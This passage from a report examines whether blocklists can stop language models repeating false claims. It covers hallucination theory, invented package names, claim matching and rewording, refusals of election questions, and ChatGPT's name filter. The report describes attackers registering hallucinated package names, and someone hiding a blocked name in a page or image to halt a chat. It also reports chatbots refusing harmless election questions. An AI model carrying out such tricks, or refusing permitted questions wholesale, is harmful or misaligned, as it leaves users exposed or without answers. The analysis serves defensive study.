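A model is *calibrated*, in their sense, if its probabilities match the frequencies in the text it learned from. More exactly, if you group statements by the probability the model gives them, each group's total probability equals its share of real text. A calibrated model must therefore give about half of its probability to statements about lunches it has never read about. It can't tell which of these lunches took place, and the possible lunches vastly outnumber the real ones, so nearly all of that half goes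 to false statements.

The argument needs an assumption about how probability is spread over facts missing from the training data. *Innovation* (2026) explains that one version of the limit no longer rules anything out once the training data is large enough. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by adding the assumption that, given the training data, no unseen statement is expected to be more common than any other. They also assume that the world does not change, although they expect real conditions to make hallucination more likely.

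Kalai and colleagues reach the same result by another route, which connects generating text with classifying it. Take a set of true texts and a much larger set of false ones. Build a test in which half of the items are true texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are false texts chosen at random. Then use the language model as a classifier, which labels a text true if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of false texts. The researchers prove that

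error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (true texts ÷ false texts) − δ

where the error rate is the probability that the model generates a false text. Here, δ is the difference between the model and the training data in the total probability of texts above the cut-off.

The proof adds up the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The false texts that it labels true each have a model probability above the cut-off, so their share of all false texts is at most the total probability that the model gives them. The true texts that it labels false lie below the cut-off. Their share of the training data is at most δ more than the model's total probability for everything below the cut-off. Most of that probability must belong to false texts, because the true texts are few and each has a probability no higher than the cut-off. The two shares add up to twice the misclassification rate, because true and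 false texts each make up half of the test.

No classifier can separate the true answer from the false ones for an arbitrary fact that the training data lacks. The earlier limit, based on the share of facts seen only once, follows from this. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the limit can't be made much stronger, because an efficient algorithm can use N training examples to train a calibrated model whose error rate is at most that share plus 13/√N.

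*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship with simple language models that choose each item by looking only at the previous one. Each model was trained on 10,000 facts about films, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the share of once-seen facts, which the theory allows because the models also became less calibrated. Miao and Kearns also made models less calibrated on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced hallucination by up to 40%. Larger language models fine-tuned on short biographies showed the same general pattern, but the size of the effect varied too much between models to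 give a formula.

The limit applies to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program makes no such errors if it looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know", but such a program is not calibrated. Post-training can make a model behave somewhat more like that program.

How often each of these errors recurs matters more to a blocklist than how many there are. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over a huge number of false statements, it will seldom repeat one, and nearly every claim in the log will appear only once. The list could then grow for years with little improvement in coverage. Popular misconceptions in the same log might repeat often, so it makes sense to calculate N1/n separately for each kind of error. Kalai and Vempala similarly extend their result to separate types of fact.

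### Invented software packages

Models do not always spread their guesses evenly. The best evidence comes from programming, where it is easy to check whether a name exists. Programmers install *packages*, ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker can then register that name and upload malware under it, so that the next programmer who follows the recommendation installs the malware.

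Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models for *We Have a Package for You!*. Half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from installation commands in the code. They also asked each model which packages its code needed, and separately which packages the original task needed. They compared all the names with lists of PyPI and npm packages.

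The models recommended packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 cases, or 19.7%, the package did not exist. These cases included 205,474 distinct names, so each invented name appeared 2.1 times on average.

These totals do not include N1, the number of names that appeared once, but N1 cannot exceed the number of distinct names. N1/n is therefore at most 205,474/440,445, or 47%. By this estimate, a blocklist of all 205,474 names would cover at least 53% of further invented names from the same mix of models and prompts. The real coverage could be lower because the researchers asked about packages twice for each code sample, so a model that gave the same invented name both times added two to the total from a single prompt.

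A list drawn from one model would also be of limited use for another. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct invented names were each unique to one model, even though several models belonged to the same families.

The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. For 43% of the prompts, the same name came back in all ten runs. For 39% it never came back, and for the rest it came back in some of the runs.

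Both results can be true because the repeat test keeps the task fixed. A model may keep inventing the same wrong name for one programming problem and a different one for the next. A blocklist's coverage then depends on how often users bring back the same problems. A company whose programmers keep asking for similar scripts could log the invented names for a few weeks and catch many of the later ones. For a public coding assistant that receives new problems every day, the same amount of logging would catch a smaller share. The 39% of names that never came back are hardly worth listing, but they are also less useful to an attacker, who needs the model to repeat the name.

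Such a list would be hard to write without first running the model, because only 13.4% of the 76,489 invented Python names were within two single-character changes of a real package name, and 48.6% needed six or more. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages, so a list for Python would block some correct answers about JavaScript unless it applied only to Python.

Spracklen and colleagues chose their models in January 2024. Of the packages recommended by the commercial models, all from OpenAI, 5.2% did not exist, compared with 21.7% for the openly available models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including one with openly available weights. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The comparison is approximate because Churilov took names from the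 installation commands and import statements in the code and did not ask the models for further packages. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may also be out of date.

All five models invented the same 104 names. A shared blocklist of those names would be short and would work for several companies' models, but its coverage depends on how often the models produce them. An earlier version of the list had 127 names, including 26 added by mistake from correct code that used real packages whose import names differ from their package names. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's data became real packages within six months, so some entries also go out of date. A list of real packages may be a better basis for filtering package names.

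### What security blocklists cover

Organisations that defend computer networks can buy or download *threat-intelligence feeds*, regularly updated lists of internet addresses, files and websites associated with attacks. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds that identify malicious files. Measuring a feed's coverage requires a separate record of what it should contain, which is rarely available. The researchers had a good substitute for one kind of threat, scanners, which are computers that search the internet for weaknesses. Scanners contact huge numbers of addresses, including unused ones, so the researchers recorded three months of traffic to a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses.

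The researchers observed 20.7 million scanners. In that period, all the scanner feeds combined listed about 425,000 addresses and contained only 1.7% of the scanners observed. Most of the entries appeared to be correct, since the traffic record confirmed 85% of them, but the feeds were far too short to cover most scanners.

But the 1.7% is a share of scanners, so it counts a computer that probed a few dozen addresses the same as one that probed a million. Busier scanners were more likely to be listed, and the feeds covered around 10% of those that contacted more than 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day. The feeds must therefore have covered more than 1.7% of all the scanning. A list of falsehoods is probably also more likely to include common claims, so it would cover a larger share of a model's false answers than of its distinct false claims.

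The feeds also had little in common. Of the addresses listed for scanning, 73% appeared in only one feed, and the figure was over 97% for spam, malware and two other categories. *A different cup of TI?* compares paid feeds from two vendors and also finds little overlap. When both vendors listed the same item, their listings were a month apart on average.

Low overlap between two catalogues of false claims suggests that their coverage is low. If catalogue B were a random sample of all the claims that both catalogues should contain, the share of B's claims that also appear in catalogue A would estimate A's coverage. For example, if A contained 30 of B's 600 claims, its coverage would be about 5%. But catalogues are not random samples. Fact-checkers tend to choose famous claims, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too high. If one catalogue concentrates on health and the other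 on elections, the estimate will be too low.

Phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, show how well blocklists work when most threats are new. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (2009) reports tests of eight browser toolbars on 191 phishing sites less than 30 minutes old. At first, most of the blocklists caught less than 20% of the sites. Twelve hours later, they contained between 47% and 83%, but 63% of the phishing campaigns had lasted less than two hours, so the coverage that mattered to users was closer to the first figure. A Good–Turing estimate from last month's phishing sites would have helped little, because the next campaign uses a new address. The two toolbars that also used heuristics to judge unlisted sites caught significantly more phishing at the start.

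Customers still pay for feeds with poor coverage. In 14 interviews for *A different cup of TI?*, security professionals seemed less concerned about coverage than earlier research had assumed. They cared more about saving their analysts' time than about detecting as many threats as possible.

The operator of a blocklist of falsehoods may also have a narrower aim than stopping every error. A wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose count equally towards coverage, but the wrong dose can do far more harm. Suppose a medical service lists 200 dangerous claims about doses, which cover only 1% of its model's false answers but would cause half of the harm. A filter that recognised every instance of these claims would prevent that half. The operator can estimate the harm from each claim by multiplying its frequency by the harm done each time. The estimates will be rough, but they may change which claims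 are worth listing.

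## Does rewording a false claim get it past the list?

Even a list of the most harmful claims works only if the filter recognises them however they are worded. Google ran into this problem in January 2026 with AI Overviews, the summaries a language model writes above Google search results.

### Two questions about liver tests

The Guardian, a British newspaper, investigated the health advice in Google's AI Overviews. When someone searched for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", the summary took no account of the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A person with serious liver disease could have concluded that their results were normal and skipped a follow-up appointment. Google then removed the summaries for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests", according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. But "lft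 reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced summaries, although people who type them want the same information, since LFT stands for liver function test.

Storyboard18 reported that, several hours after the Guardian's article, independent checks found no summaries for any of the variants, although Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, a separate feature of its search engine.

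Google told The Independent that it does not comment on individual removals, but that it makes "broad improvements" when summaries miss context and also takes action under its policies. Its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". If so, a list of false statements would not have helped much, because the danger came from what the summaries left out. It is then easier to block the question than the answer, but people can word a question in many ways.

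Google described a different approach in May 2024, after AI Overviews recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza. It wrote that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one" but works on updates that also help with queries it has not seen before. It listed changes including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and forum posts, and stricter conditions for showing summaries about health. In January 2026, Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* described the removals as limited to specific flagged phrases. Google has not explained how it made the removals, so they may have come from a list of queries or from a wider change that took some hours to reach reworded queries.

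A list of exact questions can still be useful if most people use the same few wordings. The Good–Turing estimate works for wordings as well as claims. If 250 wordings appear only once in a log of 1,000 searches for normal liver values, a list of every logged wording would block summaries for about 75% of future searches for those values. The real figure may be lower, because some people who get no summary will try again in other words.

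### Linking a new text to a known claim

A filter has to compare meanings to catch wordings that nobody has logged. Fact-checkers have a similar problem when a politician repeats a claim they have already checked. Linking a new text to an existing fact-check is called *claim matching*. Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues (2020) made it a research task in its own right in *That is a Known Lie*. Given a statement, their system has to rank a list of fact-checked claims so that those that help to check the statement come first.

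Researchers call the fast search for a shortlist *retrieval* and the closer comparison that reorders it *reranking*. A filter also needs a *threshold*, the score at which the best candidate counts as a match.

Shaar and colleagues collected 768 pairs in which PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had linked a politician's statement to a claim it had already checked. For each statement, the system had to find the right claim in a list of 16,636. They also paired 1,000 tweets with claims from Snopes, a site that investigates rumours, using a list of 10,396 claims.

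Most of the paired texts had few words in common. The researchers measured overlap using cosine similarity, with rare words weighted more heavily. Only 8% of the PolitiFact pairs scored above 0.75, and 27% scored above 0.25. For Snopes, the shares were 1% and 50%. The researchers also read 100 of the PolitiFact pairs and judged that approximate string matching would not easily find 48 of them. No one had reworded these claims to evade a filter.

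The table shows how often a right claim came first in the ranking or among the top 20.

| Method | PolitiFact, first | PolitiFact, top 20 | Snopes, first | Snopes, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 38% | 57% | 56% | 81% |
| Embeddings | 36% | 50% | 46% | 72% |
| Both, with reranking | 54% | 79% | 69% | 93% |

The 2020 embeddings did worse than a method that only matches shared words. Combining the two worked better because they capture different kinds of similarity. Part of the improvement on PolitiFact came from searching the full text of the fact-checking articles, since longer text is more likely to contain the politician's words.

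A match that helps a fact-checker can be wrong for a blocklist. One pair in the data links the statement "Hillary wants to give amnesty" to a fact-check of the claim that Hillary Clinton "wants to have open borders". The fact-check is useful background, but amnesty and open borders are different policies, so a filter should not block one claim because the other is on its list. Another statement, about Libya, corresponds to two fact-checks because it contains two claims. A long answer from a language model may contain dozens, and a matcher that compares the whole answer with each entry could easily miss one. Splitting the answer into separate claims first would work better.

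### How close is close enough?

These rankings do not test the threshold, because every statement in the PolitiFact and Snopes data has a matching fact-check. Most of the answers a filter checks match nothing on the list, but even an unrelated answer has a nearest entry, so the filter needs the threshold to rule out a match.

For the entry "cold tea cures colour blindness", an embedding model might give the following similarities. The scores are invented for illustration.

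| Sentence | Makes the listed claim? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cold tea can cure colour blindness. | yes | 0.97 |
| Chilled tea makes colour blindness go away. | yes | 0.89 |
| No drink can cure colour blindness. | no | 0.86 |
| Iced tea restores normal colour vision. | yes | 0.81 |
| Tinted lenses help some people with colour blindness. | no | 0.77 |
| Colour blindness is more common in men. | no | 0.73 |
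| After a month of iced tea, people can tell red from green. | yes | 0.70 |
| Black tea contains caffeine even when it is cold. | no | 0.66 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the filter blocks one of the four false sentences and no true ones. At 0.85, it blocks two false sentences and one true one. At 0.75, it blocks three false sentences and two true ones, and at 0.65, it blocks all eight sentences. No threshold separates the false sentences from the true ones, because some true sentences score higher than some wordings of the false claim.

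Real systems have the same difficulty. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a system that splits text into separate claims and detects duplicates using a similarity threshold, which its developers settled on setting at 0.92. At 0.80, the system can count "born in 1921" and "reigned from 1927" as duplicates when they describe the same person. At 0.95, it misses real duplicates such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y".

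The New York Times used the same number, 0.92, as the threshold for flagging duplicate pages in its search tool for the Epstein files, a large release of documents connected with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) reports a test in which people judged 400 pairs of pages. The tool found 86% of the duplicates, but only 28% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. The developers had adjusted the threshold in response to reporters' feedback and preferred to set aside too many pages rather than too few. A blocklist operator could hardly accept 28% precision, since most of the blocked answers would be blocked by mistake. The test compared whole pages and used a different similarity score, so the two systems' thresholds are not comparable. An operator has to choose a threshold by testing it on examples from its own model, and test it again after changing the embeddings.

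The right threshold also depends on the length of the list. Suppose that an answer that makes no listed claim has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any particular entry by mistake. With 100 entries, about 0.1% of such answers match at least one entry. With 10,000 entries, the share is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

This calculation treats the comparisons as independent. In practice, the filter's mistakes would cluster in answers about the subjects on the list, but a longer list still gives each answer more chances to match an entry. An operator who adds entries to improve coverage may therefore have to raise the threshold, which would make the filter miss more rewordings of claims already on the list.

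Better judgement in the reranking step makes this trade-off less severe. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that reviews scientific papers and has to match its own list of a paper's claims with a reference list. A similarity search finds candidate pairs, and a separate step then judges whether both statements make the same claim under the same conditions. In an audit of 600 candidate pairs, 96.4% of the matches the system reported were correct (precision), and it found 94.1% of the true matches (recall). The task was easier than searching a large catalogue, because the system compared each claim only with claims from the same paper.

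### Capital letters can matter more than a full rewrite

Magomere and colleagues measured which edits make retrieval fail. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, edit the claims from two existing datasets in 14 ways and check that each edited claim still matched its fact-check. They then tested 12 retrieval methods, almost all of them embedding models. Their measure, *mean average precision*, depends on how high the right fact-check ranks. A claim with only one right fact-check scores 1 if that fact-check comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table shows the change in the average score, in percentage points, for three of the models on a dataset of tweets and short fact-checked claims.

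| Edit | all-distilroberta-v1 | sentence-t5-large | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital letters | −35.4 | −9.9 | −0.6 |
| Many typos and slang | −13.9 | −5.4 | 0.0 |
| Jamaican Patois | −11.4 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| All names replaced | −5.4 | −5.4 | −0.3 |
| Extensive rewrite by a language model | +5.3 | +1.7 | −0.2 |

The smaller models did badly with capital letters because they treat "apple" and "Apple" as different words. Models that ignore capitals were unaffected, so converting all text to lower case would solve this. Extensive rewrites sometimes improved the results, perhaps because a language model puts a messy tweet into clearer words. None of these edits had much effect on NV-Embed-v2, which its developers built from a much larger language model.

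These results are mostly reassuring for a filter that checks a model's output, because language models normally use standard spelling and the edits that caused the most trouble are typical of human typing. These edits matter more for a filter that checks users' questions, such as a block on particular searches.

Replacing names, for example changing "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study", caused more trouble when the system had to search full fact-checking articles. On the second dataset, which contains such articles, NV-Embed-v2 lost 13 points when GPT-4o replaced every name, and still lost almost 12 after reranking. A model that repeats a familiar myth but invents the name of the university behind it could get past a matcher in the same way.

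The researchers also tried several remedies on all-mpnet-base-v2, a smaller model that many systems use. Its score on claims with typos was 0.68. The score rose to 0.78 when GPT-4o first rewrote each claim in a standard form, and to 0.89 when the researchers also fine-tuned the embedding model on matching pairs. Rewriting every answer this way takes time and computing power, although it may use fewer resources than running a very large embedding model.

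New subjects were a bigger problem than edits. The researchers collected another 721 claims from a different period and platform, most of them from five fact-checking organisations. NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.64 on these, compared with about 0.97 on the unedited tweets. The new claims were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. But a matcher's score on a public benchmark is a poor guide to how it will perform on other kinds of text.

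The test of edits may have been too easy. People who checked a sample found that every edit GPT-4o accepted was valid, but that it also rejected almost half of the valid edits. If it tended to reject the more unusual wordings, real users would cause more misses than the table shows.

### Finding a claim in another language

Magomere and colleagues tested only English, but a model can repeat the same falsehood in dozens of languages. In *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) describe a competition in which 31 teams tried to match social media posts with fact-checked claims in several languages. The organisers started with a collection of 205,751 claims from 142 fact-checking organisations and added newer posts and claims for the final test. Each system returned ten claims for every post and succeeded if at least one was a correct match.

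The best system succeeded for 96% of posts, averaged over ten languages, when the post and the claim were in the same language, and for 86% when they could be in different languages. A method that translated everything into English and then looked for shared words succeeded for 81% and 60%, respectively.

The size of the list again seems to have mattered. The best system found a matching claim for every Malay post when it had only 686 Malay claims to search, but for 92% of English posts when it had 145,287.

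Polish and Turkish were not in the training data, and scores in them were generally lower. The organisers conclude that systems still have difficulty with unfamiliar languages. But the shared-words method, which does not learn from training examples, scored below its average in both languages too, so some of the Polish and Turkish posts may have been harder to match. The best system also did no better in English than in Polish.

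The score for pairs in different languages mainly reflects a few language combinations. Hindi posts matched with English claims make up about 44% of these pairs, and most of the rest also include English. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a filter with a list in Polish would catch the same claim in Thai.

An operator does not need a separate list for each language. In a competition to match posts with claims, one team, TIFIN India, translated everything into English, while another, RACAI, used an embedding model that handles many languages. Both teams' systems ranked a right answer in the top ten for about 94% of posts in the same-language part, and for 81% and 82% in the cross-language part. A blocklist needs a stricter result than a top-ten ranking. As in the PolitiFact data, every post in the competition had a matching claim, so these figures don't measure how often the systems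 would wrongly match a post that has none.

### Blocks on election questions in ten languages

Chatbot companies have also had trouble applying a safeguard evenly across languages. In 2024, Microsoft and Google made their chatbots refuse questions about elections, after researchers found factual errors in about 30% of Microsoft Copilot's answers to such questions. These blocks covered a whole subject instead of a list of false claims, but they still had to detect the subject in different wordings.

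Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tested chatbots on behalf of AI Forensics, an organisation that audits online platforms, and reported the results in *Chatbots*. They wrote 50 questions about the European Parliament election and 50 about the American presidential election, and translated them into nine other languages. Native speakers checked the translations. The researchers put each version to Copilot twice, for 2,000 queries in total. Copilot blocked 90% of the questions about the European election in English, 80% in Polish, 74% in Italian and 72% in French, but only 28% in German.

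The number of speakers does not explain this pattern, because German has more speakers in the European Union than Polish. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) could not determine whether the cause was a lack of data, a technical oversight or a decision by Microsoft.

In another test, they changed only the election-related words in a small set of questions in five languages. Copilot blocked 91% of the versions about the United States and 72% of those about the European Union. In Dutch, the figures were 74% and 39%. In a larger set of 20 matched questions in ten languages, the overall difference was only 2 percentage points, so the effect of such words depends heavily on the language and the question.

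Google's Gemini blocked 98% of election questions in a smaller test with five languages. Refusing a whole subject stops rewordings fairly reliably, because the filter only has to recognise the subject, not the claim. But a user who asks when the polls close will also get no answer. The version of Gemini that software developers use did not have the block, so the same question in the same words could get an answer there.

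Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues again asked Copilot 50 questions about the European election in four languages. It blocked 30% of the questions in English, down from 90%, and 28% in Polish, down from 80%. Copilot now treated the four languages more equally, but only because it blocked far fewer questions overall. The researchers discovered the change by chance, and Microsoft had not explained it. A company that builds its own service on such a chatbot would have to repeat its tests regularly to notice such a change.

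Later audits found similar problems. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation* found that ChatGPT's search feature blocked election questions even less consistently than Copilot and Gemini, and that its behaviour could vary from one attempt to the next. Gemini had refused questions about the 2025 German election, but it gave inaccurate answers in Democracy Reporting International's later tests. The organisation suggested that Google might have changed its policy or might be applying its restrictions unevenly.

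Once a chatbot answers such questions, an audit has to check its answers as well as its refusals. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models in English and Spanish with 20 questions for each of ten American states, to compare the quality of their answers. Five of the questions for each state were about disputed claims or past controversies.

### The model's own corrections depend on wording too

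Wording also matters when a developer relies on the model itself, rather than a list, to correct false claims. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models that can identify a claim as false when asked to verify it do not always object when the claim merely appears in a request for information. They also object less often when the user attributes the claim to a textbook than to a friend, and this holds across languages.

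Detectors trained on a model's internal activity can depend on wording too. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), such detectors fell from near-perfect performance to little better than chance on paraphrased questions.

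## What does a blocklist stop by mistake?

A filter can catch reworded versions of a false claim by blocking something they are all likely to contain, such as the name of the person the claim is about. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a filter of this kind from 2023. It blocked true statements as well as false ones, and it affected people who only shared a name with someone on the list.

### Names that ended a ChatGPT conversation

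In early 2023, ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been found guilty in a bribery case at a company owned by Australia's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers told Fortune (2023) that he was the one who reported the bribes and was never charged. He threatened to sue. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

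About a month after the threat, a reader pointed out that ChatGPT could not discuss Hood at all, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. By early December 2024, users had found six names with the same effect. If one of them came up in any context, ChatGPT displayed an error message such as "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat.

The filter seems to have checked the model's output. A Wall Street Journal article in the AI Incident Database describes ChatGPT stopping partway through an answer and erasing the text already shown. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error also occurred when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The question contained the name only in reverse, so the filter must have found it in the answer.

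OpenAI confirmed very little about the list. It first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it removed the block. It told the New York Times that the tool had flagged the name for privacy protection, but it would not comment on individual cases. The other explanations come from reporters and users.

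| Name | Possible reason for the block | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | False bribery claim and threat to sue | Ars Technica's report of an agreement with OpenAI |
| Jonathan Turley, American law professor | False claim of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that never existed | Inference from his public complaint |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Request to delete his data | Inference from his own post about such requests |
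| Jonathan Zittrain, Harvard law professor | None known | None |
| David Faber | None known | None |
| David Mayer | Mistake by one of OpenAI's tools | OpenAI's statement |

Legal action does not explain the list. Turley told 404 Media that he had not sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but Ars Technica found that ChatGPT could still say his name. Techdirt accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, replied that the filter dated from the Hood settlement and that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting. His reply is reasonable evidence about why Hood's name was filtered, but weak evidence about the other names, since OpenAI was not answering questions about them.

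Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the tool was meant to protect, if any. One candidate is a theatre historian who had already suffered from a different list, a terrorist watch list that included a Chechen rebel who had once used his name (AI Incident Database, *Incident 855*). No evidence connects this to ChatGPT, but both lists have the same weakness, which is that many people can share a name.

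The block on Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from saying anything about him, whether the false claim or the fact that he had exposed the bribery. Ars Technica describes other side effects. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Someone who didn't want ChatGPT to read a web page could add one of the blocked names to it. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, ended a chat by hiding "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of a maths problem. A user who uploaded such a picture might never find out why the chat had stopped.

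The filter had no effect on OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. A model used through the API could still output Hood's name, and so could still repeat the false claim about him unless OpenAI had prevented it some other way.

### Can a filter block one wrong detail about a person?

Two complaints by noyb, an Austrian non-profit that campaigns for data protection, concern whether a block is an adequate remedy. They rely on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected.

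The first complaint, from April 2024, is about a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date, and OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase it. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the unnamed public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could block information in response to certain prompts, such as those with his name, but that this would block everything about him.

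OpenAI's reported position is true of a filter that looks only for a name, but it doesn't show that a more precise filter is impossible. A same-claim classifier could in principle stop only the answers that give Schrems a date of birth. But it would have to stop any date except the right one, because a model that guesses may give a different wrong date next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. It would also make some mistakes.

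The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The crimes and the sentence were invented, but noyb's *Complaint* (2025) points out that ChatGPT had his home town and the number of his sons right. No catalogue would have contained this claim before ChatGPT produced it. The complaint asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him.

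By then, OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT to search the web when users asked about people, and noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Unlike a name filter, this kept his name usable. But noyb objects that the false information may still be inside the model, and argues that the law applies to data a company holds as well as data it shows. Whether the law covers such statements at all is uncertain. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that the answer depends on whether an invented statement appears factual or fictional.

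Neither complaint has led to a decision. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement of the first in May 2024, and in September it concluded that the case was not Austria's alone. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026. The Irish authority has also taken over the Norwegian complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in November 2026.

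A settled Irish case helps explain why OpenAI cannot simply remove a person from its training data. In the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI says that it has no index of the people mentioned in the data. It can search for something specific, such as an email address, but that would miss other mentions of the same person. An email address normally belongs to one person, so the search should return few irrelevant texts. A search for "David Mayer" would find more of the texts about any one David Mayer, but also texts about all the others.

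### Why most of the stopped answers can be good ones

Even a matcher that rarely makes mistakes can stop more good answers than bad ones. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 answers contain a listed falsehood. A matcher stops 90 of them and wrongly stops 2% of the other 9,900 answers, which is 198. Only 90 of the 288 stopped answers contain a listed falsehood, so the matcher's precision is about 31%.

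The reason is the low *base rate*, the share of all answers that contain what the filter is looking for. If b is the base rate, d the share of listed falsehoods that the matcher catches and f the share of other answers that it wrongly stops, then

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

In the example, b is 0.01, so there are 99 answers without a listed falsehood for every answer with one. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

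| Case | Rightly stopped | Wrongly stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Matcher catches all 100 falsehoods | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| Matcher wrongly stops 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Matcher wrongly stops 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Only 10 answers contain a listed falsehood | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Catching every falsehood hardly improves the filter's precision, but wrongly blocking a twentieth as many good answers raises it to 90%. The last row shows a drawback of combining a filter with training. If a developer fine-tunes the model until it repeats the listed claims a tenth as often, the filter catches only a tenth as many falsehoods but still wrongly blocks almost as many good answers.

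The same argument has been familiar in computer security since 1999, when Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied it to systems that search activity logs for break-ins. His example is a small organisation whose computers record a million log entries a day. Two attempted break-ins a day leave traces in ten entries each, so 20 entries in a million are suspicious. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of the others, 66% of the entries it flags are suspicious. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, that share falls to about 2%.

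Axelsson's main concern was the person who has to investigate the alarms. He cites research on the operators of power stations and other plants, which suggests that most people lose faith in a device when half of its alarms are false. A filter that blocks answers automatically has no investigator who could lose faith in it, but it also has nobody to review its mistakes. A user who gets an error message usually can't tell whether the blocked answer was false.

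A filter with low precision can still be worth using. In the example, 98% of the good answers still reach users. If the 90 falsehoods give dangerous drug doses, an operator might accept losing 198 good answers to stop them. It would make little sense to lose that many to stop a superstition about mirrors.

A *learned detector*, a classifier trained to recognise false statements in general, has an advantage because its targets are more common. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 answers contain a falsehood of any kind, including the 100 on the list. A detector that catches only 60% of them and wrongly stops 5% of the 9,000 good answers has much worse error rates than the matcher. But it stops 600 false answers and 450 good ones, so its precision is 57%. It also stops more than twice as many good answers as the matcher does.

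That advantage shrinks as models improve. If a later model makes only 100 false statements in 10,000 answers, the same detector stops 60 of them and 495 good answers, and its precision drops to 11%. An operator who measured precision on the old model would overestimate it on the new one, even if the detector's error rates had not changed.

One remedy is to give the stopped answers a second, slower and more careful check. In the matcher example, this check runs on only 288 answers instead of 10,000, which takes far less time. Of those 288, 31% contain a listed falsehood. If the check confirms 95% of the true matches and 5% of the mistaken ones, the filter blocks about 86 falsehoods and 10 good answers, and precision rises to about 90%. But if both checks mistake a correction for the claim it corrects, the filter will still block the correction.

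### A correction contains the claim it corrects

A correction normally has to state the claim it denies, so a blocklist meant to stop the claim can easily block the correction too. Philosophers distinguish between *using* words to assert something and *mentioning* them, for example to quote or discuss them. A person who writes "The label claims that cold tea cures colour blindness" mentions the claim without asserting it.

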